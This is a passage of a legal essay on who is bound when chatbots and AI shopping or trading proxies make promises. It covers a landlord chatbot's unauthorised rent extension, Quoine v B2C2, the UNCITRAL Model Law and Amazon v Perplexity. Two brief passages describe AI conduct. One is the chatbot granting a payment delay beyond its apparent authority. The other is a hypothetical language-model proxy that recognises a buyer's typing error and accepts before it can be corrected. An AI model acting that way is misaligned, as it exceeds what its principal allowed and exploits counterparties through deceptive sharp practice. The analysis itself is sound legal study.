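### Why a promise to wait is hard to enforce

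Courts generally enforce a promise only if the other side gives something in return, which lawyers call consideration. Giacomelli would have handed over a car, but Mack offered to pay money she already owed, and to pay it late, so Colony would have gained nothing it was not already entitled to.

The classic case is Foakes v Beer, which the House of Lords decided in 1884. Dr Foakes owed Mrs Beer £2,090 19s under a court judgment. She agreed in writing to take no further action if he paid £500 at once and the rest in instalments of £150 every six months. He paid all of it, and she then claimed interest for the delay. She won because, in return for her patience, he had given her only what the court had already ordered him to pay. Lord Blackburn nearly dissented because he thought people in business knew that prompt payment of part of a debt could be worth more to them than insisting on the whole.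 Many landlords might likewise prefer a tenant who pays on the 30th to an empty apartment.

A North Carolina statute softens this rule, but not in a way that helps Mack. If a creditor agrees to accept a smaller sum in full settlement and the debtor pays it, the debt is gone. If Olivia had agreed to take $3,000 and Mack had paid it that afternoon, Mack would have had a good argument that she no longer owed the other $934.17, provided Olivia's agreement counted as Colony's. The statute doesn't cover a creditor who agrees to wait for the full amount.

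A small concession from Mack, such as a $50 fee that her lease did not require, could have changed the analysis. She might also have had a claim over the hole in the bathroom ceiling, because North Carolina landlords must keep homes fit to live in and tenants can sometimes recover part of their rent when a landlord doesn't. If she had dropped such a claim in exchange for three more weeks, the two sides would have settled a real dispute, and courts readily enforce settlements. Olivia apologised for the hole, but nobody seems to have bargained over it.

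### Waiver, estoppel and the lease

Without consideration, Mack would have to rely on doctrines that hold people to a promise even if they got nothing in return. One is waiver, the voluntary surrender of a right. In Winder v Martin (1922) the North Carolina Supreme Court held that a landlord who accepts rent, knowing that the tenant has broken the lease, cannot then evict the tenant for that breach. A statute now allows leases to say that accepting part of the rent is not a waiver. Mack had not paid Colony anything after the email, so her waiver argument rests on Olivia's words alone.

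The more useful precedent is Wachovia Bank v Rubish (1982), a dispute over a tenant's failure to give written notice that he was renewing his lease. The state's Supreme Court accepted that a landlord's promise not to insist on a term like this can be binding without consideration if the tenant relied on the promise to his detriment. This comes close to promissory estoppel, the rule that a person cannot go back on a promise if someone else has reasonably relied on it and breaking it would be unjust.

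Mack would therefore have to show what she did, or failed to do, because of the email. She may have put off looking for another apartment or borrowing the money, or even given up an appeal. If the magistrate ruled on 6 November, she had until the 16th to appeal, and a tenant who believes she has reached an agreement with her landlord has little reason to go back to court. Giving up an appeal because of the email would be strong evidence of reliance, although tenants who appeal generally have to keep paying rent to the court clerk to stay in the meantime. If the ruling came in October, her time to appeal had run out before Olivia wrote to her.

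North Carolina also limits the use of promissory estoppel. In Home Electric v Hall & Underdown (1987), a contractor had relied on a subcontractor's bid and sued when the subcontractor backed out. The state's Court of Appeals refused to award damages on that basis because North Carolina courts had allowed the doctrine only as a defence. While Mack was still in her apartment, she could argue that the promise prevented Colony from removing her. Once she was in a hotel and wanted compensation, she was making the kind of claim the court had rejected, which means that a landlord in this position does better by breaking its promise quickly.

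Colony could also argue that its notice of 16 November restored the deadline. A person who waives a deadline can usually restore it by giving reasonable notice, unless the other side has already relied on the waiver, but three days is very little time to find almost $4,000 or a new home. Another possible argument is that a waiver must be intentional and no human at Colony intended anything. This is weaker than it sounds, because courts infer intention from conduct. If Olivia is a tool, as most American authority holds, then sending the email was Colony's own conduct, whether or not anybody in the office read it.

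Many leases also contain a clause that forbids changes unless both sides sign them, and another that prevents the landlord's leniency from counting as a waiver. These clauses are weaker in North Carolina than they look. In Son-Shine Grading v ADC Construction (1984), the Court of Appeals held that the parties to a written contract can modify or waive its terms orally, or by conduct that "naturally and justly" leads the other side to believe they have done so, even if the contract requires changes to be in writing. Mack has an email, which is better evidence than an oral promise. If her lease requires a signature, she could point to the complex's name at the bottom of the email, but that probably doesn't count as a signature any more than "Quinn" did.

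None of these doctrines gives her an easy route to damages, but a consumer-protection claim might. North Carolina's statute on unfair and deceptive business practices covers residential landlords and triples whatever damages a court awards. Suppose Mack paid $990 for a hotel, at $90 a night for the eleven nights from 19 to 29 November, and would otherwise have owed $400 in rent for those nights. Her loss would be $590, or $1,770 after tripling. Like Moffatt, who recovered for misleading information without proving a contract, she would not need to show that the landlord had made her a binding promise. She would have to prove that the email was deceptive and that it caused the loss, and Colony would reply that she was going to lose the apartment anyway.

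### Authority to settle

Mack would also have to show that the promise can be attributed to Colony, unless a court treats Olivia as a tool. Courts are unusually careful about who may settle a dispute for someone else, and they have developed most of the rules in cases about lawyers. A lawyer can run a lawsuit without asking the client about every step, but normally needs the client's consent to settle, because settling ends the client's claim.

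American and English courts disagree about what happens when a lawyer settles without the client's permission. In Fennell v TLB Kent (1989), a man was suing his former employer for discrimination, and his lawyer agreed by telephone to settle for $10,000. The man objected, and a federal appeals court in New York held that the settlement did not bind him, because the other side cannot assume that a lawyer may settle just because his client hired him and let him negotiate.

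In Waugh v Clifford (1982), the buyers of some badly built houses settled with the builders' solicitors, who agreed that the builders would buy the houses back at an independent valuation. The builders had given instructions not to agree to this, but the message did not reach the solicitor handling the case in time. The English Court of Appeal held the builders to the deal, reasoning that a solicitor conducting a case has apparent authority to settle it and that it would be "officious" of the other side to demand proof. This rule protects the other side, whereas the American rule protects the client by leaving the other side to check the lawyer's authority.

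Colony could use Fennell to argue that Olivia's job was to handle questions about rent. Telling a tenant what she owes or how to pay it is very different from changing when she has to pay, let alone calling off an eviction. A new front-desk employee would probably have no authority to do either.

Colony had announced that Olivia could answer questions, but its first email of 8 November also asked Mack to name a payment date. A person whose job is to ask debtors when they will pay can usually accept a reasonable answer, or there would be little point in asking. The missing label also helps Mack. Residents knew that Olivia's messages were supposed to be labelled as AI, so an unlabelled email in the complex's name looked like a decision by the staff. On these facts, Mack has a respectable case that Colony gave Olivia apparent authority to agree to a payment date. Her case that Olivia also had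 apparent authority to suspend a court-ordered lockout is weaker, especially if Mack knew about the judgment.

Both rules are tolerable for lawyers because anyone who loses out when a lawyer settles without permission can sue the lawyer, who normally carries insurance. Mack cannot sue Olivia. Mack could have protected herself by calling the leasing office on Monday 9 November and asking for a named manager to confirm in writing that Colony would not evict her before the 30th. She could also have asked the court clerk whether there was a judgment against her. It is hard to blame her for doing neither, since her landlord had just agreed in writing.

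### North Carolina's "Bot Bill"

State senator Jim Burgin told WRAL that someone should have reviewed the documents before evicting Mack. He has spent three years trying to pass a "Bot Bill" that would require businesses to tell people when they are communicating with AI, and he plans to try again in the next session. "I think notification is one thing, and I think liability is another," he said.

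He probably meant one or both of two bills with the same title. Burgin introduced Senate Bill 624 in March 2025, and it was still in committee in March 2026. UNC School of Government's *Bill Summary for S 624 (2025-2026)* (2025) describes a new chapter of state law on licensing chatbots. Senate Bill 963, the North Carolina General Assembly's *AI Chatbots-Licensing, Safety, & Privacy* (2026), contains a similar chapter and went to the Senate's rules committee on 4 May 2026. A Wake Forest Law Review article, *Paging Dr. Chatbot* (2026), discusses Senate Bill 624 as a measure on AI in health care, so promises about rent were probably not its main target.

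A disclosure rule might have prompted Mack to call the office, but it would not have settled whether Colony was bound, which is the distinction Burgin drew. To settle that, legislators would have to make any business that uses software to discuss debts with customers bound by the extensions the software grants, unless the customer knew the software had no power to grant them. They would also have to make those extensions binding without consideration, since otherwise a landlord could accept full responsibility for the promise and still break it.

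### Software that both sides agreed to obey

Some software settles disputes, and the result is binding because both sides agreed beforehand to accept it. The simplest kind is blind bidding. Each side privately enters the figure it would accept, and the program announces a settlement if the figures are close enough.

Suppose a landlord claims $3,900 in rent and the tenant argues that a hole in the ceiling made the apartment worth less. They agree to three rounds of bargaining. If the landlord's demand is no more than $200 above the tenant's offer in any round, they will settle at the midpoint.

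| Round | Landlord's demand | Tenant's offer | Gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,700 | $2,500 | $1,200 | No settlement |
| 2 | $3,400 | $2,900 | $500 | No settlement |
| 3 | $3,200 | $3,060 | $140 | Settlement at $3,130 |

If the third round had failed, neither side would have learned the other's figures, so the tenant could offer $3,060 without the landlord treating it as the starting point for the next negotiation. The method rewards some exaggeration. If the landlord would have taken $3,000 and had bid that in the last round, the rent would have settled at $3,030. By asking for $200 more, it gained $100. But if it had asked for $3,300, the gap would have been $240 and there would have been no deal.

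The tenant could enforce this settlement far more easily than Mack can enforce hers. Each side gave consideration by promising to accept the outcome in exchange for the other's promise, and the tenant gave up her argument about the ceiling. Authority is not in question, because the landlord entered its own figures and the program only applied a formula.

In 2019 a Canadian company, iCan Systems, used a program of this type called Smartsettle ONE to resolve a small claim in England over £2,000 in unpaid fees for a counselling course. The dispute had lasted three months, and the program settled it in less than an hour, according to the trade site Legal Futures. Press reports called the program a robot mediator. It did not decide who was right, and it could not commit either side to a figure outside the limits that side had set.

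An arbitrator does decide who is right, and the losing side has to pay even if it disagrees with the amount. The American Arbitration Association, a large private provider of arbitration, introduced an AI arbitrator in November 2025 for construction disputes that the parties submit on documents alone. Both sides must opt in. The system analyses the claims and evidence and drafts an award, then a human arbitrator reviews the draft, makes any needed changes and signs it. Arbitration statutes commonly require an arbitrator to sign or otherwise authenticate an award before a court will enforce it.

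## Quoine v B2C2 and the UN model law: bargains nobody intended

People who use blind bidding or an AI arbitrator agree beforehand to accept what the software produces. Traders on Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, had done the same. On the night of 19 April 2017, the exchange's software committed two of them to buy Ether at about 250 times the market price, and nobody involved knew until the next morning. Quoine reversed the trades and the seller sued. The programs in the case were simple and followed fixed rules, but courts will probably start from this case when two AI proxies strike a bargain that neither principal expected.

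### How the trades happened

An exchange needs market-makers, firms that constantly offer to buy and sell so that other traders can always find a price. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) records that Quoine did about 98 per cent of the market-making on its own exchange, using a program that took prices from other exchanges. On 13 April Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update the program, so it could no longer read outside prices and stopped placing orders. Someone had also disabled the warning that would have reported the fault. Over the next six days traders used up most of the remaining orders.

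Two customers, the firm Pulsar Trading Capital and a man named Yu Tomita, had borrowed Ether from Quoine to speculate in Bitcoin. With so few orders to go by, Quoine's software calculated that they might be unable to repay. It then bought Ether for them, as Quoine had designed it to, at the best price on the exchange, whatever that was.

The best price came from B2C2, an English trading firm. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had written software that calculated prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. The software could not run without orders, so he had given it a fallback price of 10 Bitcoin for one Ether. The market rate was about 0.04. In 13 trades, B2C2's software sold 309.2518 Ether, normally worth about 12.4 Bitcoin, for 3,092.517116 Bitcoin. Quoine's software had committed Pulsar, which had about 13.5 Bitcoin, to pay about 3,000.

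At 6.15 the next morning B2C2 emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown" and asked for an urgent call. Quoine cancelled the trades that day and moved the currency back, even though a filled order was "irreversible" under its terms. Quoine relied on a risk statement on its website that allowed it to cancel trades made at an "aberrant value", but it had not given users enough notice to make that statement part of the contract.

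The Court of Appeal held, by four judges to one, that Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2. The trial had left damages for later, so the court did not decide what Quoine owed. The trial judge had refused to make Quoine hand over the Bitcoin because its price had risen so much by then that the order would have caused Quoine substantial hardship.

### Whose knowledge counts

The judges readily found that the programs had made contracts. The owner of a car park is bound by the ticket its machine issues, even if no attendant knows a car has arrived. An English court had held in 2007 that insurers were similarly bound by policies that shared software issued in their names. Quoine's main defence was that the contracts rested on a mistake.

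One side's mistake does not normally undo a contract, since otherwise nobody could rely on an agreed price. Singapore law makes two exceptions. A contract is void, meaning it never existed, if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side actually knew about the mistake. Deliberately avoiding finding out counts as knowing. A court can also set a contract aside if the other side did not know about the mistake but ought to have known, and also behaved unconscionably, for example by exploiting the mistake. English law probably does not have this second exception.

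The mistake must generally be about the contract's terms. In Smith v Hughes (1871), a racehorse trainer agreed to buy oats, then refused them because they were new and he wanted old ones. The farmer could keep quiet and insist on payment if he knew only that the trainer believed the oats were old, but not if he knew the trainer thought the farmer was promising old oats.

The majority in Quoine found no mistake about a term. Both programs had worked as their designers intended and produced the price. Pulsar and Tomita had wrongly assumed that the exchange would function properly, a mistake more like the trainer's private belief about the oats.

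In case that was wrong, the majority also considered whether B2C2 had known of the mistake. Nobody at B2C2 had watched the trades happen, so the judges examined the knowledge of the programmer, Boonen. B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning it always gave the same output for the same input, so it did only what he had programmed it to do. The judges asked whether he had written it with actual or constructive knowledge that only someone making a mistake would ever accept his offer, and whether he was trying to exploit that mistake. Constructive knowledge is what a reasonable person in his position would have known.

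The relevant period runs from the writing of the program until the contract is made, and anything the person running the program learns in that time counts. If Boonen had discovered the fault at noon and left his software running to profit from it at midnight, B2C2 would have lost. What he learned the next morning did not count, because the contracts had already been made.

Boonen had chosen the fallback price mainly to keep his software running and to protect B2C2 if something extraordinary happened. He started with a very high figure, then reduced it to 50 and later to 10. He thought a trade at that price was unlikely and had not considered customers who borrowed from the exchange. The trial judge found his choice opportunistic but not sinister, and the majority agreed.

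The majority's approach provides certainty, and the traders could have bargained for a right to review their trades. But the approach also favours a programmer who does not think hard about his own prices. If Boonen had asked himself who would pay 250 times the going rate, he might have concluded that only someone making a mistake would, and B2C2's case would have been weaker.

### Lord Mance's dissent

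Jonathan Mance, a former deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, sat on the case as an international judge and would have let Quoine cancel the trades. He agreed that there was no mistake about a term, but he thought the error was serious enough for a court to set the contracts aside on grounds of fairness. He described computers as "outworkers, not overlords" and asked what any reasonable trader would have thought, knowing what had happened. In his view, any such trader would have had to conclude that the prices resulted from a gross error, and B2C2 itself had blamed a breakdown as soon as it saw them.

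Lord Mance argued that hardly anyone could satisfy the majority's test. Boonen would have had to foresee this particular breakdown, or to believe that nobody would accept his price except by mistake. When people trade face to face, courts consider market conditions at the time. In Hartog v Colin & Shields (1939), sellers of hare skins quoted a price per pound that they had meant per piece, and the buyer could not hold them to it because anyone in the trade would have noticed the mistake. Lord Mance saw no reason to ignore such evidence just because programs had made the bargain.

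The majority replied that the traders had chosen to trade without a last look at the terms, and that a court should not give them one afterwards. This is a fair point about unusual prices, but a weaker one about prices that neither side would defend.

Resale is a more practical problem for Lord Mance's approach. Before Quoine reversed the trades, B2C2's software had resold slightly under a third of the Bitcoin on nine other exchanges. He noted that nobody had relied on those sales as a reason to refuse cancellation, and his approach would protect a later innocent buyer. But software can resell goods within minutes, so relief that depends on the first buyer still having them may often come too late.

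Lord Mance also doubted that Quoine could have had even apparent authority to bind a customer to such a sale, because most of the Bitcoin its software sold for Pulsar did not exist. Neither side had argued the point. If they had, the court might have decided the case on ordinary agency law rather than on anybody's state of mind.

### Programs that compose their own terms

The majority stated its test only for deterministic programs. The trial judge had expected the law to develop, especially for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

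Boonen had typed the figure 10, so a court could ask him why. Suppose a timber supplier's proxy runs on a language model instructed to get a good price for oak. A buyer's proxy mistakenly offers €400 a board instead of €40, and the supplier's proxy accepts at once. It is unclear who counts as the programmer. The company that trained the model has never heard of the supplier. The employee who wrote the instructions did not think about mistaken offers, and the model might reply differently if it received the same message again. Nobody decided in advance how to handle an offer of €400, so there is no state of mind to examine, and the supplier keeps the windfall under the majority's test.

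The result is odder still if the model's log shows that it recognised €400 as a typing error and accepted quickly, before the buyer could correct it. If a human clerk had done this, the law would treat the supplier as knowing what the clerk knew, and the contract would be void. But if the proxy is only a tool, no clerk's knowledge counts against the supplier, which would gain from sharp practice that none of its staff had planned or noticed.

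A court could adapt the test by treating whoever wrote the instructions and put the proxy to work as the programmer. The majority also considered what the person running a program learns later, so a supplier who saw its proxy profit from obvious errors in May and left it running would be treated as knowing about them in June, though it would still keep its first windfall. Lord Mance's test needs no such adjustment, because a reasonable trader would react to €400 the same way whether a fixed rule or a language model produced the acceptance.

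Language models also weaken the majority's other reason for rejecting the defence. Quoine's customers could not show a mistake about a term because all the software had done what its designers wanted. A proxy that writes 400 when its instructions specify 40 has not done what its user wanted. Its error looks much more like an employee's clerical error, which is a mistake about a term. The buyer would therefore find it easier than Quoine did to prove its own mistake, but harder to prove that the supplier knew about it.

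### The UN Model Law

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) drafts laws that countries can copy into their own legislation. It adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024, and that December the General Assembly recommended it to all states. Kern argues in *From Code to Consent* that UNCITRAL's earlier texts on electronic commerce did not adequately address AI's autonomy.

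UNCITRAL (2025) published the Model Law with an official guide. Article 1 defines an automated system as a computer system that can carry out actions "without the necessary review or intervention of a natural person". The word "necessary" means that a system still qualifies if a manager happens to supervise it. The definition covers both deterministic and non-deterministic systems, so it includes B2C2's software and a language model. The drafters left out words such as "autonomous" and "decision" to avoid implying that software has a will of its own. Under Article 5, a contract is not invalid merely because no human reviewed what the software did to make it.

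Article 7 covers attribution, meaning who is treated as having done what the software does. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for deciding this, that procedure applies. Otherwise the act is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. Courts should look for the person with the strongest link to the act, and may consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The user does not need to have known what the system was doing, and cannot deny the act simply because it was unexpected.

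This helps a counterparty a good deal. A furniture maker whose proxy accepted €55 a board could not argue that the proxy alone had accepted it. Article 7 would also require a court to look for the person behind an AI system, so the court could not stop at the system's lack of legal status, as the Hangzhou court did in its first reason.

But Article 7 only attributes the act, and leaves the legal consequences of attribution to other law. Even if Olivia's email was Colony's own act, Colony could still argue that its promise to wait for the rent was unenforceable. Agency law also still applies, so if a purchasing firm runs a proxy on behalf of a hospital, the order may be the firm's act under Article 7, but agency law decides whether the hospital must pay. The Model Law does not cover the software's provider, so a user that has to pay for its proxy's error must pursue the provider separately.

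Under Article 10, a party that breaks a legal rule cannot escape the consequences merely because it used an automated system, unless another law allows it to. UNCITRAL intends this to include breaking a contract. If the furniture maker's payment software fails to pay for the boards on time, the company is in breach, just as it would be if its bookkeeper had forgotten.

These rules do little to help a counterparty check a promise beforehand. The drafters considered requiring businesses to disclose information about their systems but decided against it. Article 9 only preserves the disclosure duties that other laws impose.

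### When a party may disown its software

Under the Model Law, a business that uses an automated system generally bears the risk of what the system does. Article 8 makes an exception for unexpected actions. UNCITRAL put the whole article in square brackets, which means that a state can adopt the rest of the Model Law without it. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, one party is not entitled to rely on an action attributed to the other if, in the light of all the circumstances, both of these conditions are met:

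- The party that the action is attributed to "could not reasonably have expected" it.
- The party that wants to rely on the action "knew or could reasonably be expected to have known" that the other did not expect it.

The article covers programming faults, outside interference, and systems that work as designed but still act unexpectedly. During the drafting, delegates described an action as unexpected if the party, knowing of it in advance, would have refused the contract or accepted it only on fundamentally different terms.

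Both conditions must be met, so a user can lose even against a counterparty who knew about the error. The better reading, which the official guide supports, is that courts should ask whether the user could have expected the particular action, not whether they could have expected errors in general. Otherwise, a seller could argue that everyone knows language models make mistakes, so a user could have expected any mistake. Article 8 would then be nearly useless for the systems it was mainly written for. A buyer whose proxy has twice ordered ten times too much would still struggle to rely on Article 8 if it happened again.

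The condition about the counterparty's knowledge is easier to meet than the rule in Singapore, because it is enough that the counterparty ought to have known, even if it behaved decently. BMW Toronto, for instance, would have had to show only that it could not reasonably have expected Quinn's price and that Giacomelli should have realised the dealership did not expect it.

Article 8 leaves much to national law, including the rules on mistake and on events beyond a party's control. It does not allocate the burden of proof or compensate a counterparty that has already spent money. It also preserves any agreement between the parties on erroneous trades, such as an exchange's rules for reversing them.

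The Model Law also does not settle the question that divided the judges in Singapore. The drafters considered a separate rule on a party's state of mind, with guidance that it might be inferred from how the party's system was designed and the circumstances in which it was used, but they dropped the idea and left the matter to judges. If Article 8 had applied to the Ether trades, a court would have had to decide what a reasonable person in B2C2's situation would have known. The majority's result follows if that person was asleep and unaware of the error, whereas someone watching the screen would have seen it at once, as Lord Mance thought. Quoine's own term that filled orders were irreversible might also have counted as an agreement to exclude Article 8.

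### American statutes and European contract terms

There is no clear sign that any state has enacted the Model Law. Such texts usually spread slowly. UNCITRAL lists 13 states with legislation based on or influenced by its 2017 model law on electronic transferable records, and most of them adopted it in 2021 or later. A Commonwealth project may speed up adoption. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes a single statute meant to help Commonwealth states adopt UNCITRAL's newer texts, including this one.

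Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) of 1999. The Massachusetts rule that two programs can make a contract by themselves comes from section 14 of the act, which Minnesota enacted as *325L.14 Automated Transactions*. The section leaves the terms of such a contract to the substantive law that applies to it, so a court has to look elsewhere for a rule on a price that nobody intended.

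The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 similarly prevents courts from rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent was involved in making it, provided the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act relies on other law to establish that attribution, whereas Article 7 of the Model Law would supply it.

Like Ontario's statute, UETA has an error rule that helps individuals who make a slip while dealing with someone else's program. A company whose own program makes the slip must rely on the ordinary law of mistake. UETA's official comments anticipated autonomous programs and left it to courts to adapt the statute to them.

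Businesses that do not want to wait for courts or legislatures can write their own rules. In *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)*, Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) propose terms that two companies could put in a framework agreement, or that an online marketplace could impose on its users. They think legislation based on the Model Law will probably take time because lawmakers have other priorities. They wrote the draft, dated 28 May, in collaboration with UNCITRAL for the European Law Institute, which develops proposals for legal reform. The institute has not approved it.

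Under the draft, each party bears the legal effects of what its own system does. The parties then choose one of four ways to deal with an unexpected outcome:

- The party whose system acted is not bound.
- It can object promptly, and it is released if the other side agrees.
- It is not bound and must promptly reject the outcome, but it can choose to accept it instead.
- It is not bound if it promptly rejects the outcome, and otherwise it is.

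The parties can also define "unexpected" by the limits stated in their contract, by what was reasonable to expect, or by the limits the user set in its own system. None of these options includes Article 8's condition about what the other side knew.

This omission could hurt suppliers. If the parties measure the outcome by the user's settings, a price ceiling that the supplier has never seen could release the furniture maker from an order that looked normal. The draft reduces this danger by requiring each side's settings to match any limits in the contract, but a contract might not contain any. The option to accept or reject also lets the furniture maker wait to see whether the price of oak moves in its favour, for as long as a court would consider its notice prompt. A supplier would be safer with limits written into the contract and a rule that silence means acceptance.

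Another proposed term, which addresses expendable proxies more directly, lets the parties list the systems that each may use. In one version, a company that uses an unlisted system is bound by what that system does, must compensate the other side for any loss, and can lose the right to plead that the outcome was unexpected. The company could not swap in a new model and blame it for the next bad bargain. But the draft is for contracts between businesses, and tenants and people selling used cars can rarely negotiate such terms.

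### Ten thousand hinges

Suppose the furniture maker tells its proxy to order 1,000 hinges at €4 each, and the proxy orders 10,000. The bill is €40,000 instead of €4,000. The instructions were clear, and the proxy has never made such an error. The parties have no special agreement about automated orders. The table compares the likely outcomes for four sellers.

| Seller | Majority in Quoine | Lord Mance | Article 8 |
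|---|---|---|---|
| A wholesaler with no reason to suspect an error | Bound to 10,000 | Bound to 10,000 | Seller can rely on 10,000 |
| A regular supplier whose clerk notices the error | No contract | No contract | Seller cannot rely on 10,000 |
| A regular supplier whose clerk should have noticed | Bound, unless the supplier acted unconscionably | Buyer can probably cancel | Seller cannot rely on 10,000 |
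| A regular supplier whose software accepts the order unread | Bound, unless the programmer or operator knew | Buyer can cancel | Uncertain |

The wholesaler sells hinges by the tens of thousands and has never dealt with the furniture maker before. Quantity is a term of the contract, and the proxy did not follow its instructions, so the furniture maker can show the kind of mistake that Quoine's customers could not. The furniture maker still loses, because the wholesaler neither knew of the mistake nor had any reason to. Lord Mance's reasonable trader would see nothing odd in the order either. The test would have to exclude the furniture maker's private instructions, or it would release every company whose software failed to follow instructions. Under Article 7 of the Model Law, the order is the furniture maker's act. Article 8 does not help, because the wholesaler could not be expected to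 know that the furniture maker had not foreseen the order.

But the furniture maker may not have to pay the full €40,000. If it refuses the extra 9,000 hinges before delivery, a court would normally award the wholesaler its loss, not the price. If the wholesaler can sell them to someone else for €3.50 each, it loses 50 cents per hinge, or €4,500, plus any extra costs.

The regular supplier, by contrast, has sold the furniture maker 1,000 hinges every quarter for three years, and the order includes a note that the hinges are for 500 cabinets, two per cabinet. If its clerk notices the discrepancy and quickly confirms the order anyway, the supplier cannot enforce it under any of the three approaches.

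The approaches differ if the clerk confirms the order without reading the note. In Singapore, the furniture maker would have to show unconscionable conduct as well as that the clerk ought to have noticed, and the majority left open how much unconscionability requires. Lord Mance thought that merely insisting on keeping the benefit of an obvious mistake after discovering it could be unconscionable. Article 8 requires no misconduct, so the supplier's carelessness is enough to stop it from relying on the order.

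If the supplier's software accepts the order overnight, the majority would consider what the people who wrote or ran that software had in mind. Someone who programmed it to confirm any order for goods in stock was probably not trying to exploit mistakes, so the furniture maker must take 10,000 hinges. Lord Mance would let it cancel, since anyone who read the order and knew the earlier ones would see the error. Under Article 8, the outcome depends on whether a reasonable supplier would have had its software compare new orders with old ones. There is a good case that it would, because the supplier already has the records and flagging an order ten times the usual size costs very little compared with a dispute over €36,000.

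Even when the furniture maker wins, it does not automatically get the 1,000 hinges it wanted. Article 8 stops the supplier from relying on the larger figure, but does not replace it with the correct one. If a Singapore court found that the clerk knew about the mistake, the whole contract would be void, and the furniture maker would have to order its hinges again.

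## Amazon v. Perplexity: does the user or the maker answer?

The furniture maker whose proxy orders ten times too many hinges probably rents the software from another company, whose servers work out what the proxy should do next. In Amazon v. Perplexity, an American appeals court decided that when an AI proxy shopped for a customer, the person acting was the customer who gave the instruction, not the company that ran the software. But the court was interpreting laws against hacking, and nobody in the case was trying to enforce or escape a purchase.

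### How Comet shops

Perplexity, an AI start-up, makes a web browser called Comet. An optional feature, the Assistant, can carry out tasks for the user, such as buying things on Amazon. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which a digital-rights group and four other organisations filed in support of Perplexity, explains that Comet has three parts. The browser and the Assistant run on the user's computer, while the AI systems that interpret her request run on Perplexity's servers. If she asks for paper towels, the process goes roughly like this:

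1. The browser requests a page from Amazon and displays it. If she has logged in before, it also sends a cookie, a string of characters that Amazon uses to recognise her.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot of the page and sends it to Perplexity's servers with her request.
3. The servers work out the next step and send back an instruction, such as to open a product page.
4. The Assistant carries out the instruction in the browser, which contacts Amazon again. The cycle repeats until the order is complete.

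According to EFF, Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly, and the user's password stays on their device. So Amazon receives an order from the customer's own computer and account. Perplexity also chose not to send a "user-agent string" that would have told Amazon when the Assistant was active. Amazon wanted that label so it could block the Assistant.

### The injunction and the appeal

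Amazon told Perplexity both before and after Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products were not welcome in its store. In November 2025 Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California statute. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, an order a court can make before trial if the plaintiff seems likely to win. She reasoned that Comet entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's.

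eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reports that the order barred Perplexity from using AI agents in the protected parts of Amazon's systems and told it to destroy the data it had obtained there. The order never took effect, as the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) explains. Chesney delayed it for a week, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, then suspended it during the appeal.

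On 4 August a three-judge panel threw out the injunction. The federal act punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the panel read that word to mean a person. It concluded that the Assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The Supreme Court had already defined access as entering a computer system. In the panel's view, the customer entered Amazon's system with the Assistant's help, while Perplexity only received screenshots and sent instructions.

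Both the customer and Perplexity directed the Assistant, so calling it a tool does not settle whose tool it was. The route the messages took mostly settled that question. The law firm Ropes & Gray compares two earlier cases that the panel discussed. In one, the Ninth Circuit held Power Ventures liable for directly causing messages to be sent on Facebook. In the other, a trial court refused to apply the act to a browser extension that passively collected data Meta had already sent to users' computers. The Assistant did more than the extension, but Perplexity's own servers had no direct contact with Amazon's.

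The act also carries criminal penalties, so courts resolve real ambiguities in it against liability. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) reports the panel's worry that Amazon's reading could make customers criminals for helping Perplexity get in. The California claim failed too because, although that statute defines access more broadly, liability still depends on who accesses a computer or causes the access. The panel also thought Amazon's evidence of harm was weak, since customers would blame the Assistant they had chosen to use if it made shopping worse.

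Amazon asked for a rehearing before eleven judges on 18 August. MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* quotes Amazon's best example, a customer who types "order paper towels" without naming a shop. Perplexity's software then picks Amazon, uses the customer's stored credentials and clicks through the pages. Amazon argued that "Perplexity made all the decisions and took all the actions."

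The example is a good reply to the claim that the customer entered Amazon, since she may not have known she was going there. It is much weaker evidence that somebody else bought the towels. A person who sends a neighbour out for paper towels can leave the choice of shop to the neighbour and still be the buyer.

The Ninth Circuit denied rehearing on 10 September. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, which relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. If the disputed statement concerns how Comet reaches Amazon, the trial judge may have to work from different facts.

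### What the ruling leaves open

Some press coverage makes the ruling sound much broader than it is. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) refers in its subheading to traffic from AI agents that "no statute lets them bar", but the panel considered only two statutes and one product. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) describes a ruling that "allows Perplexity to shop on Amazon.com". The panel removed an order that forbade this but did not give Perplexity a right to be served, and a footnote preserves Amazon's power to regulate access through its terms of service.

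The panel wrote that it was not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and that it had not decided whether Perplexity could avoid liability in other contexts, including tort claims (claims over wrongs, such as negligence, that don't depend on a contract). Because the appeal was over a preliminary injunction, the panel judged only who would probably win on the evidence so far. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* notes that the result might change if an AI company had more control over its agent or if its servers contacted the website directly.

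The ruling also doesn't make customers pay for whatever Comet orders. Suppose a customer asks for one $25 pack of paper towels and Comet orders 40, for $1,000. By the panel's reasoning, she accessed Amazon's computers, but contract law determines whether she agreed to buy 40 packs. The seller received an ordinary order from her account and could rely on it unless the quantity was plainly a mistake.

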